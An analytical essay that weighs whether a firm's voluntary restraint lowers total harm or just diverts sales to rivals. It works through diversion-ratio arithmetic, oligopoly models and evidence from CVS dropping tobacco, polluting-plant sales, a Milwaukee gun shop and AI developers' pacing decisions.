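# When a careful firm holds back: does harm fall, or do rivals take the market?

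## What one firm's restraint is, and how its effect is counted

A firm shows restraint when it gives up sales, customers, features or speed to reduce harm, though no law requires it to. It may expect the harm to come from the product or from some of the people who want it. For example, a pharmacy chain might stop selling cigarettes, or an AI developer might delay training its next model. Whether total harm then falls depends largely on how buyers and rivals respond. Buyers may stop using the product or get it elsewhere, and rivals may follow the firm's lead or serve its former customers.

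Those who favor restraint expect it to remove harm directly and to change what others do. In February 2014 CVS Caremark, one of the largest American pharmacy chains, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. Myers (2014), in *CVS Caremark Sets Powerful Example with Decision to Stop Selling Tobacco Products*, welcomed the decision on behalf of an anti-smoking campaign because it would make cigarettes less available and set an example for other retailers. President Obama also praised the example in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2014). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains more fully how an example might work. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and wins recruits and customers by its conduct, which gives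 rivals a commercial reason to match it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is an executive's recollection, and his company gains if people believe it, but others could check the mechanism he describes.

The opposing view is that refusal only sends buyers to someone worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore declines to commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, though it concedes that the situation it fears has not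 yet arisen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI companies and policymakers similarly fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The argument is much older than AI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has defended coal exports by arguing that other countries would replace them with dirtier fuel and global emissions would rise, an argument that an article in The Conversation calls the drug dealer's defence.

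### "Someone else will"

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this argument the "replacement logic" and find it among arms exporters, banks that sell toxic products and doctors who overprescribe opioids. In their analysis, it rests on three premises: sellers have moral preferences that they cannot act on without losing market share; they care about the final consequences of what they do; and purchasers benefit when the seller behaves badly, so a seller who behaves better loses demand. People tend to forget the last premise. Where buyers prefer the more careful seller, restraint brings in customers and the argument does not apply.

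Dewatripont and Tirole also distinguish two ways a seller might count harm. Under "narrow bracketing", a doctor considers only the opioids they prescribe, and can be content to have stopped even if every patient gets the same pills elsewhere. Under "broad bracketing", the doctor considers total opioid use, which is the count needed to tell whether restraint reduces harm.

The phrase "someone else will" can mean that refusing would change nothing or that refusing would do damage. Each claim takes different facts to establish. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the first the inconsequence argument. The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, used it when Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014. He called the gas's origin a "rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. Albanese's claim about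 coal is the second, stronger one.

### The accounting

A short formula keeps the claims apart:

**Change in harm = −q·h(own) + D·q·h(rival) + S**

Here q is the number of units the firm gives up, where a unit is one sale, loan, download or use. The expected harm per unit is h, which can differ between the firm and its rivals. D is the diversion ratio, the share of those units that rivals pick up. It runs from 0, if every buyer stops, to 1, if they all switch. S stands for indirect effects.

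The diversion ratio comes from merger control. The US Department of Justice defines it as the fraction of one product's lost unit sales that would go to a second product. For a firm's restraint, the relevant ratio covers sales diverted to all rivals together. Analysts have used the term both for the fraction of departing customers who switch to a rival and for the rival's added sales as a fraction of the sales lost, an ambiguity that ten Kate and Niels (2014) set out to resolve in *The Diversion Story*. Suppose a smoker who bought ten packs a month at one shop switches to another and buys six there. Diversion is 1 if measured by customers but 0.6 if measured by sales. Harm depends on the quantity smoked, so D has to be a ratio of sales.

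The same restraint can lower or raise total harm, depending on how harmful the rivals' product is. If a firm gives up 100 units that each do harm of 1, and D is 0.6, it removes 100 units of harm and rivals make 60 extra sales. If the rivals' product does harm of 1.5 per unit, those sales add 90 and total harm falls by 10. At 2 per unit, they add 120 and total harm rises by 20.

Leaving S aside, the direct effects cancel when

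**D × h(rival)/h(own) = 1**

which is the break-even point. With D at 0.6, it falls where rivals are about 1.67 times as harmful per unit. If rivals are no more harmful than the firm, the product cannot exceed 1, and the most that an opponent of restraint can say is that it achieves nothing. To say that it makes matters worse, the opponent has to show that rivals do more harm per unit and that enough buyers switch: more than half of the lost sales if rivals are twice as harmful, more than a tenth if they are ten times as harmful. A firm's belief that it is the careful one in its market is therefore a claim in need of evidence. It is also a convenient claim for a firm that would rather go on selling.

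A small firm may object that its sales are too few to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this objection in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits, recounted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019). Each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the thefts leave all the villagers without lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a lunch's worth of harm. A small q still gives a small reduction, and when rivals are equally harmful, only a D close to 1 can bring the direct benefit to nothing.

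When a seller leaves a market, some of the harm it caused can end rather than pass to a rival. Christensen argues that selling arms to oppressive regimes does "expressed harms" to the victims, and that these add to the total, whereas the material harms may only replace those another supplier would have caused. Christensen also notes that an additional seller can push prices down, which lets a regime buy more weapons. By the same reasoning, a seller's departure can raise prices and reduce total purchases, which lowers D.

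### Indirect effects

The last term, S, covers rivals who copy the firm, governments that legislate or decide not to, anyone who retaliates, and any future influence the firm gains or loses. A negative S means less harm. S can easily outweigh all the other terms combined. In the case where harm rises by 20, suppose rivals were already selling 1,000 units at a harm of 2 each. If the firm's example led them to make those sales 1 percent less harmful, that would cancel the increase, and if it led them to make those sales 1 percent more harmful, the increase would double.

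On this view, Anthropic's two arguments are compatible. Its warning about pausing alone is mostly about D and the harm rivals do, while Amodei's Race to the Top is about S. Amodei also acknowledges a tension within S, because a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

Those who leave can lose influence. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally oriented public pension funds owned more of their shares, even though they saw no sign of more shareholder proposals or votes against directors. They suggest that selling fossil fuel stocks may therefore leave companies polluting more than if green investors had stayed. This is an analogy, because shareholders are in a different position from sellers. In arms sales, though, sellers openly consider their own influence. The Stimson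 Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* traces Washington's reluctance to suspend weapons transfers to fears of losing political influence over the recipient and of competitors stepping in.

S is hard to measure, so advocates on either side can assume whatever value supports their conclusion. A claim about S deserves weight when it specifies which rival changed course or which law passed, and gives some reason to think this would not have happened anyway.

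### Forms of restraint

**Leaving a product line.** When a firm drops a product, q is all of its sales of that product. The effect depends heavily on whether the firm makes the product or only resells it. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell to force a 45 percent cut in emissions by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn the fuel that Shell sells. According to The Hague Court of Appeal's *Hague court denies claim for reduction in Shell's CO2 emissions* (2024), the judges thought an order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by no longer trading in fuel that it buys from third parties. Other companies would take over the trade and emissions would not fall. In the terms above, D is 1 and the harm per unit is the same. An expert named Druce had made the same point in a report that Milieudefensie (2024) contested in its pleading.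 The argument is persuasive for resale but much less so for a company that shuts its own wells or mines, since that takes supply out of the market. The Conversation's article contrasts an arrested street dealer, whom someone replaces at once, with coal, which comes from mines with very different costs, some of which can operate only when world prices are high. Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy report that Queensland's Land Court repeatedly accepted the argument that "if we don't mine it, someone else will", but that courts in New South Wales and the United States rejected it.

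**Refusing some customers.** A supplier might sell tear gas in general but not to a particular police force. Here q is small, and the relevant h is the harm these customers would do, which may be far above average. Turning away 1 percent of buyers could remove much more than 1 percent of the harm.

A firm that makes its product safer also reduces harm on the sales it keeps, so the formula needs an extra term. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units with a harm of 1 each, lowers the harm to 0.9, and loses 100 buyers who preferred the old version. The 900 remaining sales do 90 less harm. Losing the 100 buyers removes another 100, but if D is 0.6, 60 of them switch to rivals. If the rivals' products are twice as harmful as the old version, those sales add back 120. Total harm falls by 70. If the firm had dropped the same 100 buyers without making its product safer, harm would have risen by 20.

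Dewatripont and Tirole show that fierce competition need not make such standards unaffordable. When competition is stiffer, a firm with higher standards loses more customers, but profit margins are also smaller, so each lost customer costs it less. The two effects cancel when prices can move freely and the cost of better conduct rises in proportion to output. They don't cancel when a regulator fixes prices, or when a highly ethical supplier is already close to making a loss, in which case it ends up imitating its less ethical rivals. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) disputes the reassuring part of this result, arguing that competition tends to drive highly ethical suppliers out of the market altogether. A firm driven out loses all its sales, including the safer ones.

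**Delaying.** *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic put off pretraining, the main early stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. The firm gives up only the use that would have occurred during the delay. Any lasting benefit has to come from the firm lowering its own h before it resumes, or from what others do in the meantime. Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead.

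**Selling the business.** A firm can also sell the harmful activity, and the evidence on this is unusually direct. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure than the sellers; for example, they were more likely to be privately held. Pollution changed no differently at the plants that were sold than at plants that were not. Selling a working plant puts D at or near 1 from the outset, because the plant keeps running. Firms still favored selling. A one-standard-deviation rise in environmental pressure made a sale 54 percent more likely, compared with 9 to 31 percent for closing plants or cutting their emissions.

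### What good evidence looks like

The plant sales also show why a firm's own figures are weak evidence of its effect. Duchin and colleagues found no decline in pollution when they added up the buyers' and sellers' plants, even though the sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160 percent on average and their chance of facing action by the Environmental Protection Agency dropped. The combined figure also addressed the concern that sellers had kept the plants they could clean up and sold the ones they could not. For cigarettes, the equivalent is total purchases across all shops or, better, the number of people smoking, because sales at the chain that stopped selling them will fall to zero whatever its customers do.

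A study also needs a comparison group. If smoking falls in the year after a retailer stops selling tobacco, it may have been falling already, or a tax may have gone up. For this reason, the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* ranks before-and-after comparisons with no untreated group among the weaker designs. Researchers can seldom choose at random which firms leave a market, so they look for natural experiments, which the University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025) defines as events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into groups. One example is a chain with many shops in some cities and none in others deciding to stop selling tobacco.

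A comparison still has to cover the right substitutes. *Effect of Massachusetts House Bill No. 4196 on electronic cigarette use* examined whether the state's temporary ban on e-cigarettes had pushed people toward ordinary cigarettes. It compared cigarette purchases in Greater Boston with those in the whole country, and found no significant change in either place and no significant difference between the two. This is some evidence against a large shift to cigarettes, but it doesn't show whether people bought e-cigarettes across the state line.

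Most of those with a reason to fund a study also have a stake in its result. A manufacturer gains from a finding that buyers just go elsewhere, while a campaign group, or a firm that wants credit for holding back, gains from a finding that they don't. A funder's stake is a reason to check how the researchers chose their comparison areas and how long they followed the buyers, though it does not make the result false.

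Much of the best data on lost sales comes from legal bans, which are only an indirect guide to what happens when one firm stops selling. South Africa banned all tobacco sales for five months in 2020. *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal* (van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek, 2022) reports three online surveys that asked smokers about their smoking before, during and after the ban. Most had kept smoking, using cigarettes they bought illegally or already had. When a single chain stops selling cigarettes, its customers can legally buy the same brands at the next shop, so more of them would probably keep smoking. But South Africa already had a large illicit trade, and a ban in a country without one might stop far more people. A ban also cannot show whether rivals would have copied a firm that stopped voluntarily, because it leaves them no choice.

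## Where the lost sales go, and what happened when a pharmacy chain dropped tobacco

When one firm stops selling a product that its rivals can still sell, unlike under a ban, the outcome depends partly on how those rivals adjust their prices and quantities. Simple economic models of these adjustments each give a value for the diversion ratio, D. The models leave out a good deal, but they provide a rough expectation to compare with a real case. The best-studied case is CVS, which stopped selling tobacco in September 2014.

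### When firms choose how much to sell

In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where buyers will take the total. Suppose there are n identical firms, each unit costs c to supply, and the price P falls in a straight line as total sales Q rise, so that P = a − bQ. Let M = (a − c)/b, the quantity people would buy if the price equaled the cost.

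A firm that sells q units earns (P − c)q. If it takes its rivals' sales as fixed, its profit is highest when

**q = M − Q**

Adding this up over all n firms gives Q = n(M − Q), so total sales are M × n/(n + 1) and each firm sells M/(n + 1). If one firm leaves, total sales become M × (n − 1)/n. The total has fallen by M/(n(n + 1)), which is only 1/n of what the departing firm used to sell. Its rivals pick up the rest:

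**D = (n − 1)/n**

Rivals don't replace all the lost sales because selling more would lower the price of everything they sell. If M is 120, for example, two firms sell 40 each. If one leaves, the other could sell 80 and keep every customer, but it earns more by selling 60 at a higher price. It picks up 20 of the 40 lost sales, so D is one half. When more firms remain, each has less influence on the price and less reason to limit its sales.

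The break-even ratio of harms is therefore n/(n − 1):

| Firms before the exit | Diversion ratio | Break-even ratio of rivals' harm per unit to the departing firm's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

When a firm has only one competitor, leaving the market raises total harm only if that competitor is more than twice as harmful per unit. In a market of ten firms, leaving raises total harm even if the rivals are just 12 percent more harmful per unit.

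Many careful firms stay in the market and spend more on each unit instead. Suppose extra care raises one firm's unit cost by a small amount k. By the same equations, that firm's sales fall by nk/(b(n + 1)) and total sales fall by k/(b(n + 1)). The fall in total sales is again 1/n of the fall in the firm's own sales, so D is (n − 1)/n, as it is when a firm leaves. But care also lowers the harm from the sales the firm keeps. Take three firms selling 30 units each, where the careful one does harm of 1 per unit and its rivals do 2. Its new safeguards reduce its sales by 3 units, and its rivals sell 2 more. That shift alone raises total harm by 1, because the careful firm does 3 less harm and its rivals do 4 more. But if the safeguards also cut harm by a tenth on the 27 units the firm still sells, they remove 2.7, and total harm falls by 1.7.

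These fractions depend on straight-line demand and on every firm starting with the same constant cost. Curved demand or unequal costs would change them. The mechanism applies more generally, in that an exit raises the price and the higher price drives some buyers away.

### When firms compete on price

Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, objected in 1883 that firms usually set prices and let buyers decide how much to buy. If the firms' goods are identical and their costs equal, any firm charging more than cost will lose its customers to one that charges slightly less. Competition pushes the price down to cost, and buyers purchase the full 120 units.

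Suppose three firms share those sales equally and one leaves. The other two still undercut each other, so the price stays at cost and buyers still take 120 units. All 40 of the departing firm's units move to its rivals, so D is 1. At that value, leaving raises total harm if the rivals are even slightly worse.

The result changes if only one rival remains. With nobody left to undercut it, that firm raises its price until it sells 60 units. It sold 60 when the two firms shared the market, so it gains no sales and D is 0. A firm thinking of leaving therefore needs to know whether the remaining sellers will still compete with one another.

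Price competition also hurts a firm that stays in the market and takes more care. If its costs rise even slightly above those of two equal rivals, and buyers see no difference between the products, it loses every customer. Few markets are this extreme, because buyers usually see some difference, if only in how far they have to travel.

The quantity model suits industries such as mining or chemicals, where firms build capacity years ahead and can't quickly add more. The price model fits shops better, since they can usually order more stock at the same wholesale price. It predicts that if a shop drops a common product, it will lose nearly all of those sales to other shops.

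### What lowers the ratio, and what raises it over time

Neither model includes geography or habit. A smoker who has to drive ten minutes further for cigarettes may buy them less often, and one who bought a pack only because it was behind the counter may not look for one elsewhere. *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which between 11 and 30 percent of cigarette purchases were unplanned. If a fifth of a shop's cigarette sales were unplanned, and none of those moved elsewhere but all the others did, D would be 0.8. It would probably be higher, since someone who misses an impulse purchase may run out sooner and buy a pack then.

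Differences between products also lower D, because some buyers would rather go without than accept a substitute. Mummalaneni and Zhang's *Using Diversion Ratios as a Measure of Brand Performance for Product Line* examined roughly 50,000 occasions on which American shops stopped stocking a particular peanut butter, and measured how much of the lost demand stayed with the same brand. Brands kept less of it in larger stores and in stores with more competing brands, where buyers had more alternatives. Mummalaneni and Zhang warn against using their ratios to predict the effects of other removals, because brands and retailers chose which products to drop. For cigarettes, it also matters who stops selling, because smokers loyal to a brand can buy it elsewhere if a single shop drops it, but not if the manufacturer discontinues it.

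Rivals may also have no room to expand. If every other plant is running at full capacity, nobody can replace the lost output, and D is 0 until someone adds capacity.

Over several years, D tends to rise because the higher price that follows an exit encourages rivals to expand and newcomers to enter. In the quantity model, one newcomer with the same costs brings the number of firms back to n and total sales back to their original level, so D equals 1 in the long run. The discount chains Family Dollar and Dollar General began selling tobacco in 2012 and 2013, before CVS stopped, according to *Corporate Tobacco Sales Decisions and Rural-Urban Disparities in Tobacco Retail Access* (2019). Across 12 southeastern states, their arrival more than made up for CVS's departure. Counting only these three chains, the number of tobacco outlets per 10,000 adults rose by 0.4 in urban counties and by 2.6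 in rural ones. The discounters had decided to sell tobacco before CVS announced its exit, so they were not responding to it.

### Selling a harmful business

When a firm closes a plant, its rivals have to find the capacity to serve its customers. If it sells the plant instead, the buyer gets that capacity and has to run it to recover the purchase price. In the quantity model, a sale to a newcomer with the same costs leaves the number of firms unchanged, so output does not fall. That fits Duchin, Gao and Xu's finding that selling plants did not reduce pollution.

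With D at 1, the sale increases harm if the new owner is even slightly less careful than the seller, and reduces it if the new owner is slightly more careful. If the buyer is an existing competitor, it may run the plant below capacity to keep prices up, and total output could then fall somewhat.

A firm also has a financial reason to sell a plant rather than close it. A buyer pays for the profits it expects from future production, and a firm that shuts the plant forgoes that payment. This may help to explain why the firms in Duchin, Gao and Xu's study favored selling.

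The cigarette companies owned the factories, so CVS had none to sell or close. The companies could send the same packs to other shops.

### CVS stops selling tobacco

CVS stopped selling tobacco at its more than 7,800 stores on September 3, 2014, about a month earlier than promised. Felberbaum (2014), in *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales (Update)*, put the chain's tobacco sales at about $1.5 billion a year. Americans spent $107.7 billion on tobacco in 2012, so CVS had about 1.4 percent of the market. All drugstores together sold less than 4 percent of the country's cigarettes. Walgreens, the largest drugstore chain, still sold them, as did Walmart.

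Since a pack of cigarettes is equally harmful wherever someone buys it, CVS's exit could not directly increase harm, and any direct benefit depended on how far D fell below 1. Glantz (2014), in *CVS pharamacies end the sale of cigarettes (including e-cigarettes until FDA regulation)*, noted on the day of the announcement that CVS had told the press it doubted the move would reduce smoking. Glantz thought this too pessimistic. He argued that millions of people visited the stores, and that removing tobacco imagery from them would help former smokers avoid relapse.

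### The company's own study

A year later CVS was more optimistic. Fortune (2015) reported the company's finding that smokers in the states where it had a large presence had bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months. *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) later presented the full study in a journal. CVS employed all of its authors at the time, paid for the research, and took part in its design, analysis and writing. That is a reason to look closely at the method, which had two parts.

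The first part followed households that scan everything they buy for a market-research firm. Of these, 8,952 bought cigarettes between June and August 2014. The researchers divided them into 185 that bought cigarettes only at CVS, 453 that bought them at CVS and elsewhere, and 8,314 that never bought them at CVS. They then counted how many, during the following year, went six months without buying cigarettes.

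Among the CVS-only households, 31 percent went half a year without buying cigarettes, compared with 19 percent of those that never bought at CVS and 11 percent of those that used both CVS and other shops. But the CVS-only households were already much lighter smokers. Half of them had bought four packs or fewer in three months, and light smokers are more likely to go half a year without a purchase whatever their local pharmacy does. After adjusting for how much and how often the households bought, and for income and other characteristics, Polinski and colleagues found the CVS-only group 38 percent more likely to stop buying than the households that never bought at CVS. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 6 to 81 percent. Households that had used both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than those that had never used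 CVS.

The researchers also compared the CVS-only group with a similar group a year earlier, when CVS still sold tobacco. In the earlier group 17 percent stopped, compared with 27 percent after the exit, while the share among all other buyers was 12 percent both times. This comparison is better because it accounts for light buyers' tendency to stop anyway. But it relies on very few households, with 20 of 121 stopping in the first year and 25 of 94 in the second.

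The household figures allow a first estimate of D. Over the three months, CVS-only households bought an average of 13 packs at CVS, and households that also shopped elsewhere bought an average of 15 there. These averages, multiplied by the number of households, come to about 2,400 packs for the first group and 6,800 for the second, so roughly three quarters of the cigarettes that CVS sold to the panel went to people who already had another supplier. If the exit led an extra tenth of CVS-only households to stop, and they were typical of their group, their purchases made up less than 3 percent of CVS's sales, which puts D at about 0.97. Among CVS-only households that bought at least three packs, the rise in stopping was 20 percentage points, which would lower D to about 0.95. Neither estimate counts people who cut down without stopping, so the true figure could be lower.

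### From 95 million packs to a diversion ratio

The 95 million figure comes from the second part of the study. Polinski and colleagues obtained monthly checkout data from supermarkets, gas stations and other kinds of shop, and divided each state's cigarette purchases by its number of adult smokers. They compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the market with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, which had no CVS stores. The data covered the 32 months before CVS stopped selling tobacco and the eight months after.

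The reported decline was 0.14 packs per smoker per month, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.22. This is a change in the trend, so the estimated shortfall grew from 0.14 packs in the first month to 0.28 in the second and more than a whole pack by the eighth. Over eight months it totaled 5.31 packs per smoker. Multiplied by the number of smokers in the 13 states, which must have been about 18 million, this gives 95.2 million packs, with an interval from 38.6 million to 151.8 million.

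To turn this into a diversion ratio, one has to know how many packs CVS had been selling. The chain had told investors that it would lose about $2 billion a year "from the tobacco shopper", as Chain Store Age reported, but about half a billion of that was for other goods that smokers bought on the same visits. Tobacco itself brought in about $1.5 billion. A table from the North Carolina Department of Revenue gives an average national price of $5.84 a pack in late 2014. If all the tobacco CVS sold had been cigarettes at that price, it would have sold about 257 million packs a year, or 171 million in eight months. Then

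**D = 1 − 95/171 ≈ 0.44**

By this estimate, more than half of CVS's cigarette sales disappeared. Mistakenly using the $2 billion figure would give 0.58. The uncertainty in the 95 million alone means the result could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.77.

The 0.44 could be too high or too low for other reasons. Some of the $1.5 billion came from cigars and chewing tobacco, so CVS sold fewer packs of cigarettes than I assumed. The 171 million covers the whole country, while the 95 million covers only 13 states. If those states accounted for two thirds of CVS's cigarette sales, D would drop to 0.17. On the other hand, pharmacies tended to charge less for tobacco than other shops, so each dollar of sales may have represented more cigarettes.

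A more serious problem is that the decline looks too big for CVS to have caused it all. By the eighth month, the estimated shortfall in the 13 states was about 21 million packs a month. By the same arithmetic, that is about what CVS had been selling each month in all 47 states where it had stores. The exit could explain the whole decline only if almost none of CVS's customers bought their cigarettes elsewhere and people who had never bought cigarettes there also cut down. CVS ran a large campaign to help people quit, which could have reached such people, and its effect would belong with the indirect effects rather than in D. But with only three comparison states, any slow divergence between them and the other 13 would look like an effect of the exit in these data.

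The 95 million also leaves out an immediate change in purchases in September 2014, which the researchers' model estimated separately from the change in trend. The model estimated an immediate increase of 0.52 packs per smoker per month, but the researchers excluded it from the total because it was not statistically significant. Over eight months, that increase would come to 4.16 packs, cancelling most of the 5.31. The net reduction would then be about 1.15 packs per smoker, or 21 million packs, and D would be about 0.88. However, a second analysis covering all 26 states for which they had data found that purchases fell more where CVS's market share was larger. In that analysis, the immediate change was a slight decrease, though again not significant.

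### What independent researchers found

Goli and Chintagunta (2021), in *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?*, used different household data and reached a different conclusion about smokers. They don't name the pharmacy chain they studied, but it announced its decision and stopped selling tobacco in the same months as CVS. In the online appendices, they compare smokers who had been loyal to that chain with smokers loyal to other drugstores. The two groups' cigarette purchases did not diverge significantly in the first six months after the exit, in the next six, or later. One of their models suggests that smokers adapted by going out for cigarettes less often and buying more each time.

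These estimates have margins of error of around 15 percent, so they don't rule out a moderate decline. If loyal customers had been buying half their cigarettes at the chain and then smoked 10 percent less overall, D would be 0.8, and the study could easily have missed that decline.

People who smoke only on some days seem to have responded more. Phillips and colleagues compared metropolitan areas by CVS's share of local pharmacies, using a large government survey from July 2014, before the exit, and January and May 2015. Where that share was in the top third, nondaily smokers cut down by an estimated 0.4 cigarettes on each day they smoked, relative to those in areas without any CVS stores. Daily smokers, who averaged 14 a day, showed no significant change. This difference would be expected if the exit mainly prevented impulse purchases, which are more common among occasional smokers. The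 researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with Rite Aid, a chain that had not changed its tobacco sales. However, the survey had only one round before the exit, so they couldn't check whether smoking trends already differed between the areas.

Occasional smokers account for few cigarettes. They made up 22 percent of the smokers in the survey and smoked about four on each smoking day. Even if they had all smoked every day, 0.4 fewer cigarettes a day would average only 0.14 packs a month across all smokers. Unlike the 0.14 in the company's study, this reduction does not grow from month to month. Over eight months, it adds up to 1.1 packs per smoker, about a fifth of the company's figure. Applied to the 13 states, it gives a D of about 0.88, or 0.83 if those states made up two thirds of CVS's cigarette sales. Since occasional smokers don't smoke every day, this study implies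 a D closer to 1.

Some evidence suggests that more smokers tried to quit. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) compared counties with many CVS stores and counties with none over the two years after the exit. The rate of quit attempts rose by 2.21 percent more in the first group, with an interval from 0.08 to 4.33. The effect appeared only in urban areas, and the balance between daily and occasional smoking did not change. Attempts often fail, and CVS's data on nicotine patches suggest that the increased interest in quitting was brief. Patch purchases rose by 4 percent immediately after the exit, but AJMC, a health-care journal, reported that they returned to their earlier level over the following months.

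The household panel and the independent studies make a D between about 0.8 and 1 more believable than the 0.44 implied by the company's headline number. If D was 0.9, and CVS held 1.4 percent of the market, national tobacco sales would have fallen by about 0.14 percent. That is small compared with the market's ordinary changes. Figures from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, show that the largest manufacturers' cigarette sales fell by 1.1 percent between 2013 and 2014, mostly before CVS stopped selling tobacco. An effect this small is very hard to detect in statewide data, so the household and survey evidence is more useful here.

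### What CVS gave up and its rivals gained

In the same purchase records, cigarette sales rose at competing drugstores within a kilometer of one of the exiting chain's stores, relative to drugstores more than ten kilometers away. The increase was smaller between 1 and 2.5 kilometers, and indistinguishable from zero beyond that. Goli and Chintagunta could not detect a similar increase at supermarkets and discount stores, which sell so many more cigarettes that one chain's customers would barely change their totals. The data therefore confirm that some smokers switched to nearby drugstores, but don't include the total needed to calculate D.

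Rivals also sold more of other products. At drugstores near the exiting chain, revenue from other products grew by about 0.04 percent for every 1 percent rise in cigarette sales, because smokers who came for cigarettes also bought things like soft drinks and snacks. Smokers who had been loyal to the exiting chain spent roughly 13 to 17 percent less there on other goods, depending on the method, while their spending on such goods across all shops hardly changed. A comparison with pharmacies in Massachusetts towns that had banned them from selling tobacco also showed a drop in sales of other goods, of 2.5 percent.

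Nonsmokers made up for part of the losses from smokers, but not all, according to Goli and Chintagunta. The chain's share of nonsmokers' drugstore trips rose by about two percentage points, entirely because of people who had seldom shopped there before. The rise began only after the chain stopped selling tobacco, seven months after the announcement, which suggests that the promise alone won no customers. INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, puts the possible cost to a retailer at up to 4 percent of gross sales.

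CVS was unusually well placed to bear that cost. The $2 billion it expected to lose was less than 2 percent of its revenue, and it earned most of its money from running prescription-drug plans for employers and insurers. Removing cigarettes also helped it in that business. Its chief medical officer told Felberbaum that selling them had made conversations awkward with the hospitals and doctors CVS wanted as partners. The discount chains had the opposite incentive, because they had started selling tobacco partly to attract smokers, who come into shops more often, and they had no hospital partners to consider.

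## Firearms: when a few sellers account for much of the harm

The harm from a gun sale, unlike a cigarette sale, depends a good deal on who the seller is and how careful they are. In the late 1990s one shop in the Milwaukee area, Badger Guns & Ammo, sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from the city's criminals soon after retail sale. In May 1999 a local newspaper reported that the shop led the country in sales of guns later linked to crime. The figures came from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers and traces recovered guns to the shops that first sold them. The day after the report, the shop stopped selling "junk guns", also called "Saturday night specials", which are small handguns that criminals liked because they were cheap and easy to hide.

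Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied the results with an interrupted time series, a method that checks whether a trend breaks at the date of a change. They added comparisons to check that any break was not part of a wider shift. They counted the guns that police took from criminals less than a year after a shop had sold them. In Milwaukee, the number of these that were junk guns fell by 96 percent. The number of all types from this dealer fell by 73 percent, and the number from all dealers across the city fell by 44 percent.

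### Whether other dealers filled the gap

The citywide figure makes it possible to estimate how many of the missing guns other dealers supplied instead. Suppose Badger had been selling 60 percent of the city's new crime guns. A 73 percent fall at the shop would then cut the city's total by 44 percent. The researchers found a fall of that size, so other dealers would have replaced none of the missing guns. If Badger's share had been 80 percent, the fall at the shop would on its own have cut the total by 58 percent. Because the actual fall was 44 percent, other dealers would have replaced about a quarter of the missing guns. Even if Badger had sold every new crime gun in Milwaukee, other dealers could not have replaced more than 40 percent.

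Because these figures count guns that reached criminals, not all guns sold, they give an estimate of D × h(rival)/h(own), the product that has to reach 1 before a firm's restraint stops reducing harm. In Milwaukee it was probably between 0 and 0.4, far below that break-even point. The estimate is rough because each percentage has a margin of error and some of the citywide fall may have had other causes, such as the publicity itself.

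The count leaves out older guns, so it would miss a used pistol that someone might have bought from an acquaintance when they could no longer get a new one from Badger. Used guns are an imperfect substitute, though. *Countermarketing and Demarketing Against Product Diversion* (Gundlach, Bradford and Wilkie, 2010) reports that criminals seek newer guns partly because an old one may link them to somebody else's crime. It cites a study in which guns made between 1996 and 1998 were about 14 percent of privately owned guns but 34 percent of those that police recovered and traced in 1999. A large fall in new crime guns therefore probably reduced the harm, though by less than 44 percent if some buyers turned to used guns. The researchers did not measure shootings.

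### How the change came undone

No law required Badger to drop junk guns, so the decision counts as restraint, but it was made under pressure. The shop had just become notorious, and it depended on a license from the agency whose figures had exposed it. Gun companies also faced many lawsuits. *Pistol Whipped* (Levy, 2001), a critique of those suits for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes dozens of cities suing gun makers and the Clinton administration threatening further claims in the summer of 1999.

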